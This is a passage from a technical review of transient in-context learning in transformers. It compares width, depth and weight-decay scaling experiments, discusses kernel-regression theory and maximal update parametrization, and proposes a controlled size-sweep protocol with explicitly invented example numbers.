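The formula has only α, β and γ to fit, and it closely reproduces the networks' predictions. The mean R² for linear regression is 0.97, and the predicted mixture weights correlate with the measured relative distances at 0.98 or higher on all three tasks. The complexity estimates are the weakest part. In three classification conditions, the networks memorized short lists more readily than the file sizes implied, and Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the generalizing predictor's size by five to get a good fit.

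The formula also starts from a network that already generalizes, so it is applied only after some initial training because untrained networks don't generalize. It therefore predicts the crossover time but not when generalization emerges.

### Three MLP widths

In the width experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues kept the residual stream at 64 dimensions and changed only the MLP. The appendix lists expansion factors of 0.5, 4 and 8, which give 32, 256 and 512 hidden units. Every network trained for 100,000 steps at the same constant learning rate. In wider networks, memorization took over at higher levels of task diversity. When they fitted the formula to these networks, β fell as the MLP widened, and they describe the fall as exponential.

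If the exponential shape is based on those three widths, the evidence for it is weak. A curve of the form *A*e<sup>−*cm*</sup>, where *m* is the MLP width, has two free parameters, so three points leave only one to test it. The conclusion that β decreases with *m* is safer.

It is also unclear how much of the change is due to β alone. Wurgaft and colleagues describe fitting three parameters for each combination of context length, task dimension and MLP width. This implies that they refitted α and γ at each width, but they don't say so for the width comparison, and they discuss only the trend in β. This matters because γ depends on the scale of the loss curve, which a wider MLP could change simply by learning faster. Without the fitted α and γ for each width, a reader can't tell whether wide networks have a weaker complexity penalty, learn faster, or both.

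To illustrate how strongly β affects the timing with invented numbers, suppose that the memorizing predictor compresses to 4,000 bits and the generalizing one to 1,000, that α is 0.5, and that γ*g* is 0.2.

| β | Complexity penalty | Crossover time | Steps for the memorizing weight to rise from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 56.7 | About 80,000 steps | About 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 21.9 | About 12,000 steps | About 6,500 |

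Lowering β from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts the penalty by a factor of 2.6. With α at 0.5, the crossover time depends on the square of the penalty, so it falls by a factor of 6.7.

Multiplying γ by 2.6 and leaving β alone would have exactly the same effect on this crossover, but the two changes have different effects at other levels of task diversity. If the list were longer and *C*<sub>M</sub> were 16,000 bits, the same cut in β would bring the crossover forward by a factor of 8.1, while the same rise in γ would still bring it forward by a factor of 6.7. Wurgaft and colleagues fit each width using networks trained at many levels of task diversity, so their data can in principle separate the two changes. But the difference between 6.7 and 8.1 is small enough that a modest error in the estimated complexities could hide it.

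The formula does not represent a network running out of capacity. In the formula, the crossover always comes eventually if the memorizing predictor has a lower loss, although it can take extremely long when the two predictors give almost the same answers. Gibson and colleagues, by contrast, propose that above a certain number of tasks, a network of a given size never switches. A falling β could mean that the network has more storage, or equally that its storage was always sufficient and became easier to use.

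By a rough count, the network seems to have had enough storage for the urn task. At the narrowest width, 32 hidden units, the one-layer network has about 20,000 weights. It could store about 16,000 bits at 0.78 bits per weight, the lowest of the estimates discussed earlier. Transient generalization appeared with 256 urns, at a width of 256. An urn with eight types of ball has seven free numbers, so 256 urns need 1,792 numbers. Even the narrowest network could store each of these with about 9 bits. With 4,096 urns, it would have about half a bit for each number. The memorization bottleneck could therefore matter at the top of the diversity range, but probably not where generalization was transient.

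### Wider embeddings on Markov chains

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* varied the embedding width instead, in two-layer networks trained on between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains with 10 states each. The networks' behaviour matched a mixture of four methods. Two retrieve the training chains that best fit the sequence, and the other two estimate the next state from the sequence alone. Within each pair, one method uses only how often each state occurs and the other uses the transitions between states. The generalizing solution is to estimate the next state from the transitions in the sequence alone.

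The researchers trained networks of seven widths from 32 to 256, each with the same estimated amount of computation, about 10<sup>16</sup> operations. Wider networks favoured the retrieval methods. The generalizing solution appeared in networks trained on 64 or more chains at the baseline width of 64, but required 1,024 chains at a width of 256.

If the MLPs widen in proportion, a network of width 256 has about 16 times as many weights as one of width 64, so the same computing budget gives it about a sixteenth of the training steps. It favoured memorization despite the shorter training. At diversities between 64 and 1,024 chains, the wide network showed no generalizing phase, so the result isn't strictly a shorter lifetime for that phase.

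In contrast, when the researchers trained every network for 10,000 steps, larger ones did better on new chains, in line with *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They think this is because larger networks learn faster and so get further in the same number of steps, and they suspect that the earlier paper's result has the same cause. Comparing networks at equal computation is a reasonable correction, but it isn't neutral either, because it gives the wide network fewer steps.

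They suggest that larger networks shift toward memorization because retrieval emerges relatively faster in them and because they have more parameters for storing the chains. The first reason seems more likely to explain the 16-fold shift. Assuming its MLP hidden layers are four times as wide, the network of width 64 has about 98,000 weights, or roughly 1,500 for each of its 64 chains. Each chain has only 90 free numbers, so storage was not scarce at the point where generalization began to appear. Gibson and colleagues later moved the corresponding boundary in their own networks by slowing learning in one part, without changing capacity.

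The experiment also included chains with only two states, which have two free numbers each. Generalization almost never appeared for these, even with 2,048 chains. Together, those chains have 4,096 free numbers, fewer than the 5,760 in 64 chains with 10 states. So the number of tasks alone is a poor guide to whether generalization appears, because the amount to learn about each task also matters.

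### A learner with unlimited width

Letting the width go to infinity is a cleaner way to remove any shortage of width. With a suitable initialization, a very wide network's hidden features barely change during training, and the network behaves like kernel regression. Kernel regression measures the similarity between a new sequence and each training sequence with a fixed function, then adds up the similarities using coefficients chosen to fit the known answers. Other ways of scaling the initial weights and learning rates let the features keep changing at infinite width, so kernel regression describes only one infinite-width limit.

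Turnbull and Simon applied kernel regression to in-context linear regression with inputs of five dimensions, seven examples per sequence and 16 training rules. They solved it exactly for up to 50,000 training sequences and used an established theory of kernel learning to predict the rest. As the number of sequences grows, the learner goes through three phases:

1. It predicts from the average of the training rules and ignores the examples.
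2. It estimates the rule from the examples, and its error on new rules reaches its lowest point.
3. It drifts toward the nearest training rule, and its error on new rules rises to that of the memorizing predictor.

The order comes from the kernel, which learns simple polynomials of its input before complicated ones. The average rule multiplied by the final input has degree one. The next useful component is

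(Σ *y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*) · *x*<sub>new</sub>

which has degree three, because each term multiplies an output, an input and the final input. When the example inputs are spread evenly over all directions, Σ *y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to the rule's coefficients plus noise. It works for rules outside the list, because it contains nothing about individual training rules.

The one-dimensional example shows why this component belongs to the memorizing predictor. The kernel trains on noisy answers from the two listed slopes, and the best possible fit to them is tanh(10*s*). The best straight line through them is 10*s*/11, which is the ridge solution. So a learner that has fitted only the straight line is generalizing, although it is on its way to memorizing. It still has to fit the bend that pushes every estimate toward +1 or −1. The first part of this bend is proportional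 to *s*³, which makes a component of degree seven.

In general, the higher-degree components depend on features of the rule list beyond its average and spread. Degree five adds a dependence on the list's skewness, and degree seven on its excess kurtosis. The rules come from a normal distribution, which has neither, so the generalizing predictor has no such components. A finite sample of rules always has some of both by chance, so the memorizing predictor does have them. The generalizing solution is therefore approximately the memorizing one cut off at degree three.

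The match is only approximate because the examples in a short context are never spread perfectly evenly. With five dimensions and seven random examples, the degree-three component recovers on average 7/13 of the rule, or about 54%. In the kernel experiment, Turnbull and Simon adjusted the inputs so that the examples in each context were evenly spread.

In this picture, the kernel keeps the generalizing component and adds further components, and the sum gives worse answers on new rules. An ability can therefore fade even when the learner loses no part of what produced it. In accounts where two circuits compete for capacity, by contrast, the network does lose part of what it learned.

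In the kernel theory, the number of training sequences, rather than width, limits how much can be learned. The kernel learns a fraction λ/(λ + ζ) of each component, where λ is the component's strength and ζ shrinks as the data grow. These fractions add up to at most the number of sequences. Generalization lasts while sequences are few because the strongest components use up this total, but more sequences leave enough for the components that memorize.

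The kernel result describes the effect of more data, not of longer training, because exact kernel regression solves one set of equations for each sample size without a training run. Transformers in these experiments usually see new sequences at every step, so data and training time grow together, but whether the two effects match still needs checking. The rise in error on new rules also occurs at sample sizes above the 50,000 sequences that Turnbull and Simon could handle, so for the exact kernel it is a prediction.

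They closed much of this gap with a second experiment, on a slightly smaller task with four dimensions, five examples and eight rules. They froze a network's 8,192 random hidden features and trained only the output layer by gradient descent on fresh sequences. Its error on new rules fell below the memorizing predictor's after roughly 100,000 to a million sequences, and climbed back after about 10 million, or about 10,000 steps. A learner whose features never change can therefore gain and lose the ability during ordinary training.

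In another run with frozen features, generalization also lasted even though the network had ample capacity to memorize. The network had 65,536 features, and memorizing the four three-dimensional rules required storing only 12 numbers. The rules had zero mean and equal spread in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network still generalized almost perfectly after nearly a billion sequences, although the theory predicts that it would eventually memorize. This was a single run, and its contexts of 96 examples favour the degree-three solution.

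So ICL can be transient without a lack of capacity, at least in linear regression, though a lack of capacity could still cause transience in other networks. The kernel theory covers one task with Gaussian inputs and has no variable for finite width, so it doesn't predict how ICL's lifetime differs between widths 64 and 256. It also doesn't describe what happened in the two-layer network that Singh and colleagues examined, where the first layer stopped doing what ICL required.

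### Transformers with altered rule lists

The transformer experiments test whether this order of learning survives when features can change. In these experiments, removing the kurtosis of the rules kept the networks generalizing. Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers on a list with about 30% of the original kurtosis. These networks began memorizing later than those trained on ordinary random rules, while those trained on rules with no kurtosis had not begun after 300,000 steps. All the lists had the same average and spread.

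The transformers had more than enough capacity to store the rules. With 12 layers, an embedding width of 256 and MLPs with 1,024 hidden units, they have about 9.4 million weights, while a list of 256 rules in eight dimensions is only 2,048 numbers. Turnbull and Simon built the altered lists from 128 rules and their mirror images to remove the skewness, which also halved what the networks had to store. Networks trained on these lists kept generalizing for longer.

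The comparison is also hard to explain with the loss-complexity formula. The lists with reduced and with zero kurtosis have the same mirrored structure and should compress to similar sizes, so under the formula only a difference in the loss gap *g* could explain why one led to memorization so much earlier. The memorizing predictors for the different lists performed only slightly differently on new rules, though that isn't quite the same as the gap on training rules. File size is probably too crude a measure of how hard a list is for a transformer to learn. All of these transformers were the same size, however, so the experiment supports the order of learning that the kernel theory predicts but doesn't show how width affects it.

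### Why the width results can point in opposite directions

The three width sweeps differ in more than their results.

| Sweep | Task | Part widened | Compared at equal | Wider networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues (2023) | Handwritten characters | Embedding, and the other parts with it | Training steps | Lose ICL more gradually |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Urns | MLP only | Training steps | Memorize at higher task diversity |
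| *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* | Markov chains | Embedding | Computation | Memorize at higher task diversity |

The MLP result is consistent with the 2023 one. Widening only the MLP adds hidden units that can store tasks but leaves the residual stream at 64 dimensions. If the memorizing and generalizing solutions compete for the stream, a wider MLP strengthens the memorizing solution without reducing that competition. The 2023 experiments with a penalty on the MLPs also fit this explanation. But the kinetic account and the memorization bottleneck also predict this effect of a wider MLP, so the result doesn't show that competition for the stream exists.

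The Markov-chain sweep is harder to reconcile because it widened the embedding too. The task may explain part of the difference. To memorize Markov chains, a network has to carry information about which chain it is seeing through the residual stream. In Gibson and colleagues' simplified model, giving this signal more dimensions let the network memorize many more chains. With handwritten characters, the query image already identifies the association to recall, so extra dimensions may help memorization less and relieve crowding more. This is a guess, since nobody has measured how each task uses the extra dimensions.

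The two sweeps also use different tests. On a new Markov chain, every memorized chain can pull the prediction away from the right answer, whereas a stored label can't displace the right answer on the relabeled test. A wide network could therefore keep ICL for longer but stop relying on it sooner, in which case the results of both sweeps would be correct.

The amount of computation also matters, because the Markov-chain networks also seemed to benefit from size when they all trained for 10,000 steps. This agrees only weakly with the 2023 sweep, since a comparison at one early step mostly shows which networks have learned the task by then, while the 2023 result is about how fast they lose it. None of the three sweeps widened the residual stream and the MLP separately on the same task, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from which part was widened and how much from the task.

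## Keeping training comparable across network sizes

Enlarging a network changes more than its capacity. With the usual settings, a wider network learns at a different speed, and its in-context learning (ICL) may be better from the start. Either change can affect how long ICL lasts, even if the two solutions never compete for capacity. Experimenters therefore have to control these changes, or at least know whether each one lengthens or shortens ICL's lifetime.

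### A fixed learning rate moves a wider network further

The Adam optimizer divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so each step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, η, however small the gradient. A hidden unit that sums *d* inputs, each of size about 1, starts with a sum of about 1 at any width, because standard initialization gives its weights random signs and a typical size of 1/√*d*. But the updates tend to push the sum in one direction, so one step shifts it by about η*d*. With η = 0.0003, the shift is 0.019 at a width of 64 and 0.077 at a width of 256.

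If memorization speeds up along with everything else, the kinetic account predicts that the wider network will lose ICL sooner. A decaying learning rate makes the difference larger. Under the inverse square-root decay of the 2023 experiments, the total distance the weights can travel grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a network that moves four times as far per unit of learning rate reaches the same point in about a sixteenth of the steps.

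A fixed learning rate should therefore make wider networks seem to lose ICL faster than their capacity alone would imply. Singh and colleagues used one training procedure for all their 2023 runs unless they stated otherwise, and ICL still faded more gently in the wider networks. Their result is more convincing if the learning rate does bias the comparison this way. It may not, because faster updates can also strengthen ICL, for example by sharpening attention more quickly.

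### The maximal update parametrization

A parametrization is a rule for changing the initial weights, learning rates and multipliers when the width changes. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) set out the maximal update parametrization (μP), which aims to make every layer's activations change by about the same amount per step at any width. They trained transformers of different widths for four Adam steps. With standard settings, the output and attention scores changed more in wider networks, while the word embeddings changed by the same amount at every width.

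Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't solve this, because a rate low enough for the attention scores leaves the embeddings barely trained. In their experiments, a transformer of width 8,192 with its own tuned learning rate still did worse than one of the same width under μP. Tuning one learning rate separately for each width therefore doesn't make the networks comparable.

μP uses different rules for different parts of the network. The table applies them to the Omniglot transformer, with width 64 as the base and 8 heads throughout, so that each head grows from 8 to 32 dimensions. The initial sizes are standard deviations for matrices that read from the residual stream.

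| Quantity | μP rule | Width 64 | Width 256, standard | Width 256, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, embeddings | Constant | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Learning rate, attention and MLPs | 1/width | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.000075 |
| Learning rate, output layer | 1/width | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.000075 |
| Initial size, attention and MLPs | 1/√width | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Initial size, output layer | 1/width | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
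| Multiplier on attention scores | 1/head size | 0.354 | 0.177 | 0.088 |

The attention rule differs from the usual one, which divides scores by the square root of the head size. The usual rule works when queries and keys are unrelated, as they are at the start of training. Training aligns them, and their dot product then grows in proportion to the head size rather than its square root.

If the image network's internal layers keep the same number of channels while the transformer widens, their learning rate should stay at 0.0003. Cutting the learning rate of every weight by a factor of four would slow character recognition in the wide runs only. That would delay in-weights learning (IWL) and make ICL last longer, which the capacity-competition account also predicts.

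It is unclear how well μP works for networks this small. Yang and colleagues found that settings generally carry over between sizes in language models above a minimum scale, such as a width of 256 and sequences of 128 tokens. The default Omniglot transformer has a width of 64 and sequences of 17 tokens. To check μP at any scale, Yang and colleagues recommend training for a few steps at each width and recording the average size of the activations in every layer. If the average in any layer grows or shrinks steadily with width, the rules aren't working or the code has a mistake.

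### Networks that barely change their features

The rule for scaling the output weights also affects how much the units in the last hidden layer have to change during training. The output is a sum over these units, each multiplied by an output weight. Suppose training has to change one output by 1 and does so only by shifting these units. At a width of 64, with output weights of about 0.125, each unit has to shift by 1/(64 × 0.125) = 0.125. At a width of 256, each unit has to shift by only 0.0625 with standard weights of 0.0625, but by 0.125 with μP weights of 0.031.

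In a very wide network with standard settings, tiny shifts in many units are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change and training behaves like kernel regression. Yang and colleagues point out that standard settings lead to this if the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the width. A tester who lowers one overall learning rate to keep wide networks stable is therefore moving them toward kernel regression.

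A network in that regime can't learn what its heads should attend to, so it can't build an induction circuit. It can still gain and lose ICL, as Turnbull and Simon's learners with fixed features did. A sweep that moves from one regime to the other compares two kinds of learner, and I know of no formula for the effect on ICL's lifetime.

The control is to measure how far the hidden activations and first-layer attention patterns have moved from their starting values when ICL peaks, and to check that this distance is similar across widths.

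### Weight decay has its own timescale

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the PyTorch version of AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Decay alone would reduce a weight to 37% of its size in about 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.01, that takes about 330,000 steps.

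Under μP, the hidden learning rate at a width of 256 is a quarter as large. If λ stays at 0.01, the decay takes 1.3 million steps. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, a penalty wears ICL down, so ICL could last up to four times as long in the wider network for this reason alone. The simple estimate of competition for the residual stream also predicts a fourfold increase, so lifetimes alone could not distinguish the two explanations.

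Yang and colleagues recommend keeping λ constant as width changes, but Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that constant λ works poorly in longer runs. They trained LLaMA-style language models and tested an assumption behind μP, that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the weights do and that this gap grows with width. The gap disappeared soon after training began, and from then on the same percentage change in the weights produced about the same percentage change in the layer's output at every width.

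Once the weights settle, that percentage change is proportional to √(ηλ). Kosson and colleagues therefore support raising λ in proportion to width, which keeps ηλ fixed. *GQA-μP* (2026), which extends μP to a variant of attention, reaches a compatible rule that λ should stay the same at every size if the decay doesn't multiply it by the learning rate.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, propose a rule in between. They measured the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch an input. In their LLaMA-style models it grew roughly as √(η/λ) × *d*<sup>0.75</sup>. Since η falls as 1/*d* under μP, raising λ in proportion to the square root of the width keeps this value constant.

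| Rule for λ | λ at width 256 | Decay timescale | Change per step, relative to width 64 | Largest stretch, relative to width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.01 | 1.3 million steps | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Square root of width | 0.02 | 670,000 steps | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Proportional to width | 0.04 | 330,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.71 |

For a study of ICL's lifetime, the proportional rule seems the best choice, because it holds both the decay timescale and the rate of change fixed. The square-root rule is useful for checking whether the result depends on that choice.

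The table also shows that μP with constant decay slows wider networks late in training, which should make ICL last longer in them, while a fixed learning rate should make it fade sooner. If ICL lasts longer in wider networks under both recipes, a mismatch in learning speed is much less likely to be the cause.

All of this evidence comes from language models far larger than the Omniglot transformer. Kosson and colleagues attribute the failure of μP's assumption to batches that are large relative to the width. The smaller network's batches probably are too, since each has 544 vectors (32 sequences of 17 positions) and the width is 64. The formulas also assume that the weights have time to settle. Under the 2023 schedule, the learning rate at step 4 million is about 0.0000095, so with λ = 0.01 the decay would take about 10 million steps. A constant learning rate is therefore better for any experiment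 on decay.

Training without weight decay, as in the 2023 default, is the simplest option. Kosson and colleagues found that the weights then keep growing and each update changes them by a shrinking percentage, but that percentage is similar across widths. The 2023 experiments on regularization are harder to extend to other widths because they added an L2 penalty to the loss. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient together with the rest of the gradient, and Yang and colleagues warn that this form of penalty doesn't work with μP, so a penalty strength chosen at a width of 64 has no clear equivalent at 256.

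### Larger heads and larger label tables

Widening the embedding with a fixed number of heads also makes each head larger. An unrelated query and key overlap by about 0.35 on average with 8 dimensions per head, and by about 0.18 with 32. Larger heads can therefore match images more precisely, which should improve ICL and make it last longer even if the stream was never crowded. But they can also help the late strategy find the right label, so the net effect could be a shorter lifetime for ICL.

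Yang and colleagues found that μP works whether the heads grow in size or in number, so a tester can try both. With very small heads of 8 dimensions, the size the default Omniglot network uses, they found that the best setting for attention was noisy and didn't carry over to wider networks. They suggest keeping heads at about 32 dimensions even when the rest of the network is small.

This allows a cleaner sweep of the residual stream's width. Every network could have 8 heads of 32 dimensions and the same number of hidden units in each MLP, whatever its embedding width. The sweep still isn't perfectly clean, because the matrices that connect these parts to the stream grow in proportion to its width. MLP width can then vary in a separate sweep. In a translation experiment by Yang and colleagues, the best learning rate under μP stayed stable when the MLP width changed by a factor of 32.

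Label embeddings and the output layer need a similar control, because they also grow with the embedding width, and the extra weights could speed up IWL and shorten ICL's lifetime. A tester could train 64 numbers per label at every width, map them into the stream with a fixed random matrix, and do the reverse at the output. A frozen image network, as in the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues, removes the remaining differences in how well networks of different sizes learn to recognize characters.

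### What extra layers change

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a training step changes the stream more in a deeper network unless something scales the changes down. If the changes from all layers point in the same direction and Adam moves every layer's weights by the same amount, going from 12 to 18 layers makes the stream change 1.5 times as much per step. This should shorten ICL's lifetime in steps, or lower its peak if training becomes unstable. It might explain the lower peak of the 18-layer network in 2023.

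The usual remedy is to multiply each block's output by a factor that is smaller for deeper networks. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) connects one such factor, 1/√*L*, to earlier work on keeping signals stable in deep networks. With this factor, the 18-layer network would still change about 1.2 times as much per step as the shallower one at the same learning rate. A factor of 1/*L* makes the two change by the same amount.

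*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) uses the 1/*L* factor and adjusts the learning rate so that every layer learns features at a similar pace. This worked for every optimizer tested, in networks of 3 to 192 layers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives similar rules for AdamW. The choice of depth rule may matter less with other optimizers. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), the best learning rate for the paper's own optimizer stayed the same under every depth rule tested, but this is weak evidence about the Adam runs in the ICL experiments.

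Greater depth also gives a network more ways to combine layers, and no scaling rule removes this effect. The two layers of an induction circuit can be chosen in 66 ways from 12 layers and in 153 ways from 18. ICL and the late strategy might therefore both form sooner in the deeper network. Because this effect is inherent to depth, the tester should report the times of emergence and crossover separately.

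### A larger network may start with a better solution

Size can also change how well the early solution works. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) derives this for transformers with linear attention, a simplified form without the usual softmax step. In their model, each layer in effect performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in the context.

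Let *r* be the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. For noise-free examples with inputs spread evenly in all directions, their theory gives the lowest loss that each depth can reach, as a share of the loss from ignoring the context. One layer reaches 1/(1 + *r*), and unlimited depth reaches 1 − *r*, or zero when *r* is at least 1. (The paper prints the one-layer result as 1/(1 + *r*)², but its general formula gives 1/(1 + *r*), and the squared version would have one layer beat unlimited depth on short contexts.)

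When there are as many examples as dimensions, the general formula gives these values:

| Layers | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 12 | 16% |
| 18 | 13% |
| Unlimited | 0% |

With very long contexts, extra layers bring no benefit in this setting, because one step is enough.

A better early solution reduces the memorizing solution's advantage, which can make ICL last longer without any change in competition. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, with the exponent from the earlier example, halving the memorizing predictor's advantage makes the crossover happen four times as late. Extra size may also improve the memorizing solution, so the tester has to measure both solutions.

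Width matters in a harder version of the task, where the inputs vary more in some directions than others and those directions change from one context to the next. Bordelon and colleagues find that the loss in this version is a sum of four terms, for training time, width, depth and context length, and that each term shrinks as a power of its variable. Suppose the terms are 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and quadrupling the width cuts its term to 0.005, which lowers the total loss by 15%. Later in training, when the time term has dropped to 0.005, the same change in width lowers the total by 27%. Control runs that train networks on ICL alone can therefore fail to show a benefit of width if they stop too early, which may apply to the ICL-only runs of 2023.

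Bordelon and colleagues also show that the early solution can depend on stored information. When the inputs always come from the same uneven distribution, the network learns the shape of that distribution and uses it to solve the task in fewer steps, but it then fails on inputs with a different shape. If the new inputs have 2.5 times the variance and the context is long, their formula gives a loss 2.25 times that of ignoring the context for a one-layer network, and about 26 times for a four-layer network. On such a test, ICL would look worse in deeper networks even if it had never faded, so the test inputs should follow the training distribution.

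Their theory covers regression with new tasks in every context, so the network has no list of tasks to memorize and ICL never fades. The theory can't predict ICL's lifetime, but it gives a reason to train an ICL-only network at every size and compare the losses. Their reduced model repeats one set of attention weights at every layer, which suggests a control for depth. Making such a transformer deeper adds computation steps but no weights, so a change in ICL's lifetime would not come from extra storage.

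### Equal steps, equal loss or equal memorization

Even well-matched networks progress at different speeds. Yang and colleagues found that under μP, wider networks generally had lower training loss than narrower ones throughout training, though they tested this with a single seed, up to a width of 32,768. The tester therefore has to decide at what point in training to compare networks of different sizes.

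Comparing networks at equal steps means that each has seen the same amount of data. This suits the practical question of whether a larger model trained on the same data will still have ICL at the end of training, but it doesn't separate the effect of capacity from that of learning speed.

Comparing networks at equal loss suits a developer who plans to stop training at a target loss, but it does little to explain why ICL fades. In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, the loss depends on the sum of the ICL score *w* and the memory score φ, so a network with *w* = 5 and φ = 0 has the same loss as one with *w* = 1 and φ = 4. On the flipped-label test, the first gives the ICL answer with 99% probability and the second with 5%.

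The best way to separate capacity from speed is to compare networks at equal memorization progress. In the same model, the strength of ICL at its balance point is *W*(*c*₃/λ), where *c*₃ is the part of the training set that the network has not yet memorized and λ is the penalty on attention. This doesn't depend on the speed of memorization, so a network that memorizes faster crosses over sooner but at the same value of *c*₃. If the networks differ only in speed, their curves of ICL strength against memorization should coincide. If a wider stream relieves competition, ICL should stay stronger in the wider network at the same level of memorization.

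Sequences that contain the correct label next to the wrong image are a suitable test of memorization, because ICL can't solve them. A log-odds score is a good measure of how strongly the network favours the correct label, because it has no ceiling. The relabeled test gives the matching score for ICL.

The curves coincide only if attention adjusts much faster than memory and the decay timescale is the same at every size. This comparison also can't test the memorization bottleneck, because a network too small to memorize never reaches the later part of the curve, and only long runs at equal steps can show that. A larger network with a better early solution would also have a higher curve, so distinguishing this from reduced competition requires the ICL-only losses.

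## Designing a size sweep and reading its outcome

No published experiment has varied the parts of a transformer one at a time while measuring how fast each network memorizes. The protocol proposed here does both, but its numbers should be corrected using a pilot before the full set of runs.

### A proposed protocol

The task comes from the 2025 experiments led by Singh, with two image-label pairs before the query, 12,800 character classes and a frozen image network. In-context learning (ICL) faded in those experiments after about 20 million training sequences, or some 600,000 steps with a batch size of 32. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps on 16 TPU cores and found that ICL faded sooner when the image vectors were fixed. Using a task on which ICL fades quickly greatly reduces the compute needed for the sweep's nearly 200 runs.

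The baseline network has 4 layers, an embedding width of 128, MLPs with 512 hidden units, and 8 attention heads of 32 dimensions each. Each sweep changes one of these and keeps the others fixed.

| Sweep | Values | Weights in the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding width | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 0.5 to 4.2 million |
| MLP width | 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 0.8 to 2.6 million |
| Heads per layer | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 0.8 to 2.6 million |
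| Depth | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0.5 to 4.2 million |

At the baseline, attention and the MLPs have equal numbers of weights, so doubling the MLP width adds as many weights as doubling the number of heads. Doubling the embedding width adds as many as doubling the depth. A 4-layer network of width 256 and an 8-layer network of width 128 both have 2.1 million weights, so if ICL lasts longer in one of them, the total number of weights can't be the reason.

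Learning rates and initial weights follow the maximal update parametrization (μP), and the label tables stay the same size at every width. The main sweep uses no weight decay, because decay alone can determine how long the capability lasts.

At every size, the tester trains networks on three kinds of data:

- Ordinary sequences, which either strategy solves.
- ICL-only sequences, whose labels change at random from one sequence to the next.
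- IWL-only sequences, where the correct label sits next to the wrong image, so the network has to use a stored association to pick it out. In-weights learning (IWL) of this kind is what replaced ICL in the 2025 network.

The four sweeps share the baseline, which leaves 13 different sizes. With three kinds of data and five seeds, that makes 13 × 3 × 5 = 195 runs. A sensible order is:

1. Train the baseline on all three kinds of data (15 runs). If ICL doesn't emerge and then fade, change the number of classes before going further. These runs also show how much lifetimes vary between seeds.
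2. Train the other 12 sizes for a few steps each, to check that activations change at a similar rate in all of them.
3. Run the embedding sweep (45 runs), which tests competition for the residual stream most directly.
4. Run the MLP sweep (45 runs), which adds storage without widening the stream.
5. Run the depth and head sweeps (90 runs).

Within each sweep, the IWL-only runs come first because they determine how long the runs on ordinary data should last. After ICL emerges, a run on ordinary data continues for 20 times as long as a network of that size takes to memorize in the IWL-only run. A fixed number of steps would give the slowest networks the least time relative to how long they take to memorize. The ICL-only runs need a separate limit because the 2025 network got stuck for a long time on ICL-only data.

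### Lifetime relative to memorization time

The main quantity is the normalized lifetime:

normalized lifetime = lifetime on ordinary data / time a same-size network takes to memorize alone

The lifetime runs from the emergence of ICL to the crossover on the flipped-label test. The tester can measure memorization time with the integral Nguyen and Reddy used to judge capacity, since it needs no accuracy threshold. Suppose the probability of the wrong label starts at one half, as it does once the network has learned to choose between the two labels in the context, and then decays exponentially with a timescale of 2 million steps. The integral is then 2 million steps. If the integral never converges, the normalized lifetime is meaningless, and the tester should report the non-convergence instead of a number.

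The following numbers are invented.

| Embedding width | Lifetime (million steps) | Memorization alone (million steps) | Normalized lifetime | Lifetime if only speed mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 128 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 256 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The wider networks memorize faster, as they would if the tester kept the same learning-rate schedule at every width. Under the kinetic account, faster memorization alone should have cut the lifetime of ICL to 2 million steps at a width of 256. The lifetime stayed at 8 million, so something in the wider network protected ICL by a factor of four. A plot of the lifetimes alone would miss this effect, because the faster memorization under the unchanged schedule cancelled it out.

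The simple estimate of competition for the residual stream, a lifetime of *q*²*d*/*r*, predicts this pattern. If *r*, the rate at which IWL adds signals, is inversely proportional to the time memorization takes on its own, then the ratio of the lifetime to that time is proportional to the width *d* and doubles when *d* doubles.

The ratio can also rise when extra width does nothing to protect ICL. Suppose the networks use weight decay, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.0004, and the tester keeps the product of the two constant across widths. Decay then takes about 8 million steps at every width. If decay alone sets how fast ICL disappears, all three lifetimes will be about 8 million steps and the ratio will rise from 2 to 8. The main sweep therefore leaves out weight decay. A few extra runs with decay, at the smallest and largest widths, would show how much it matters.

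### What each outcome favors

The table describes what happens as one dimension of the network grows.

| Outcome | Favors | Also possible | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized lifetime rises with embedding width but not with MLP width | Competition for the residual stream | The two strategies share parts, and extra dimensions separate them | Enlarge the heads at a fixed embedding width |
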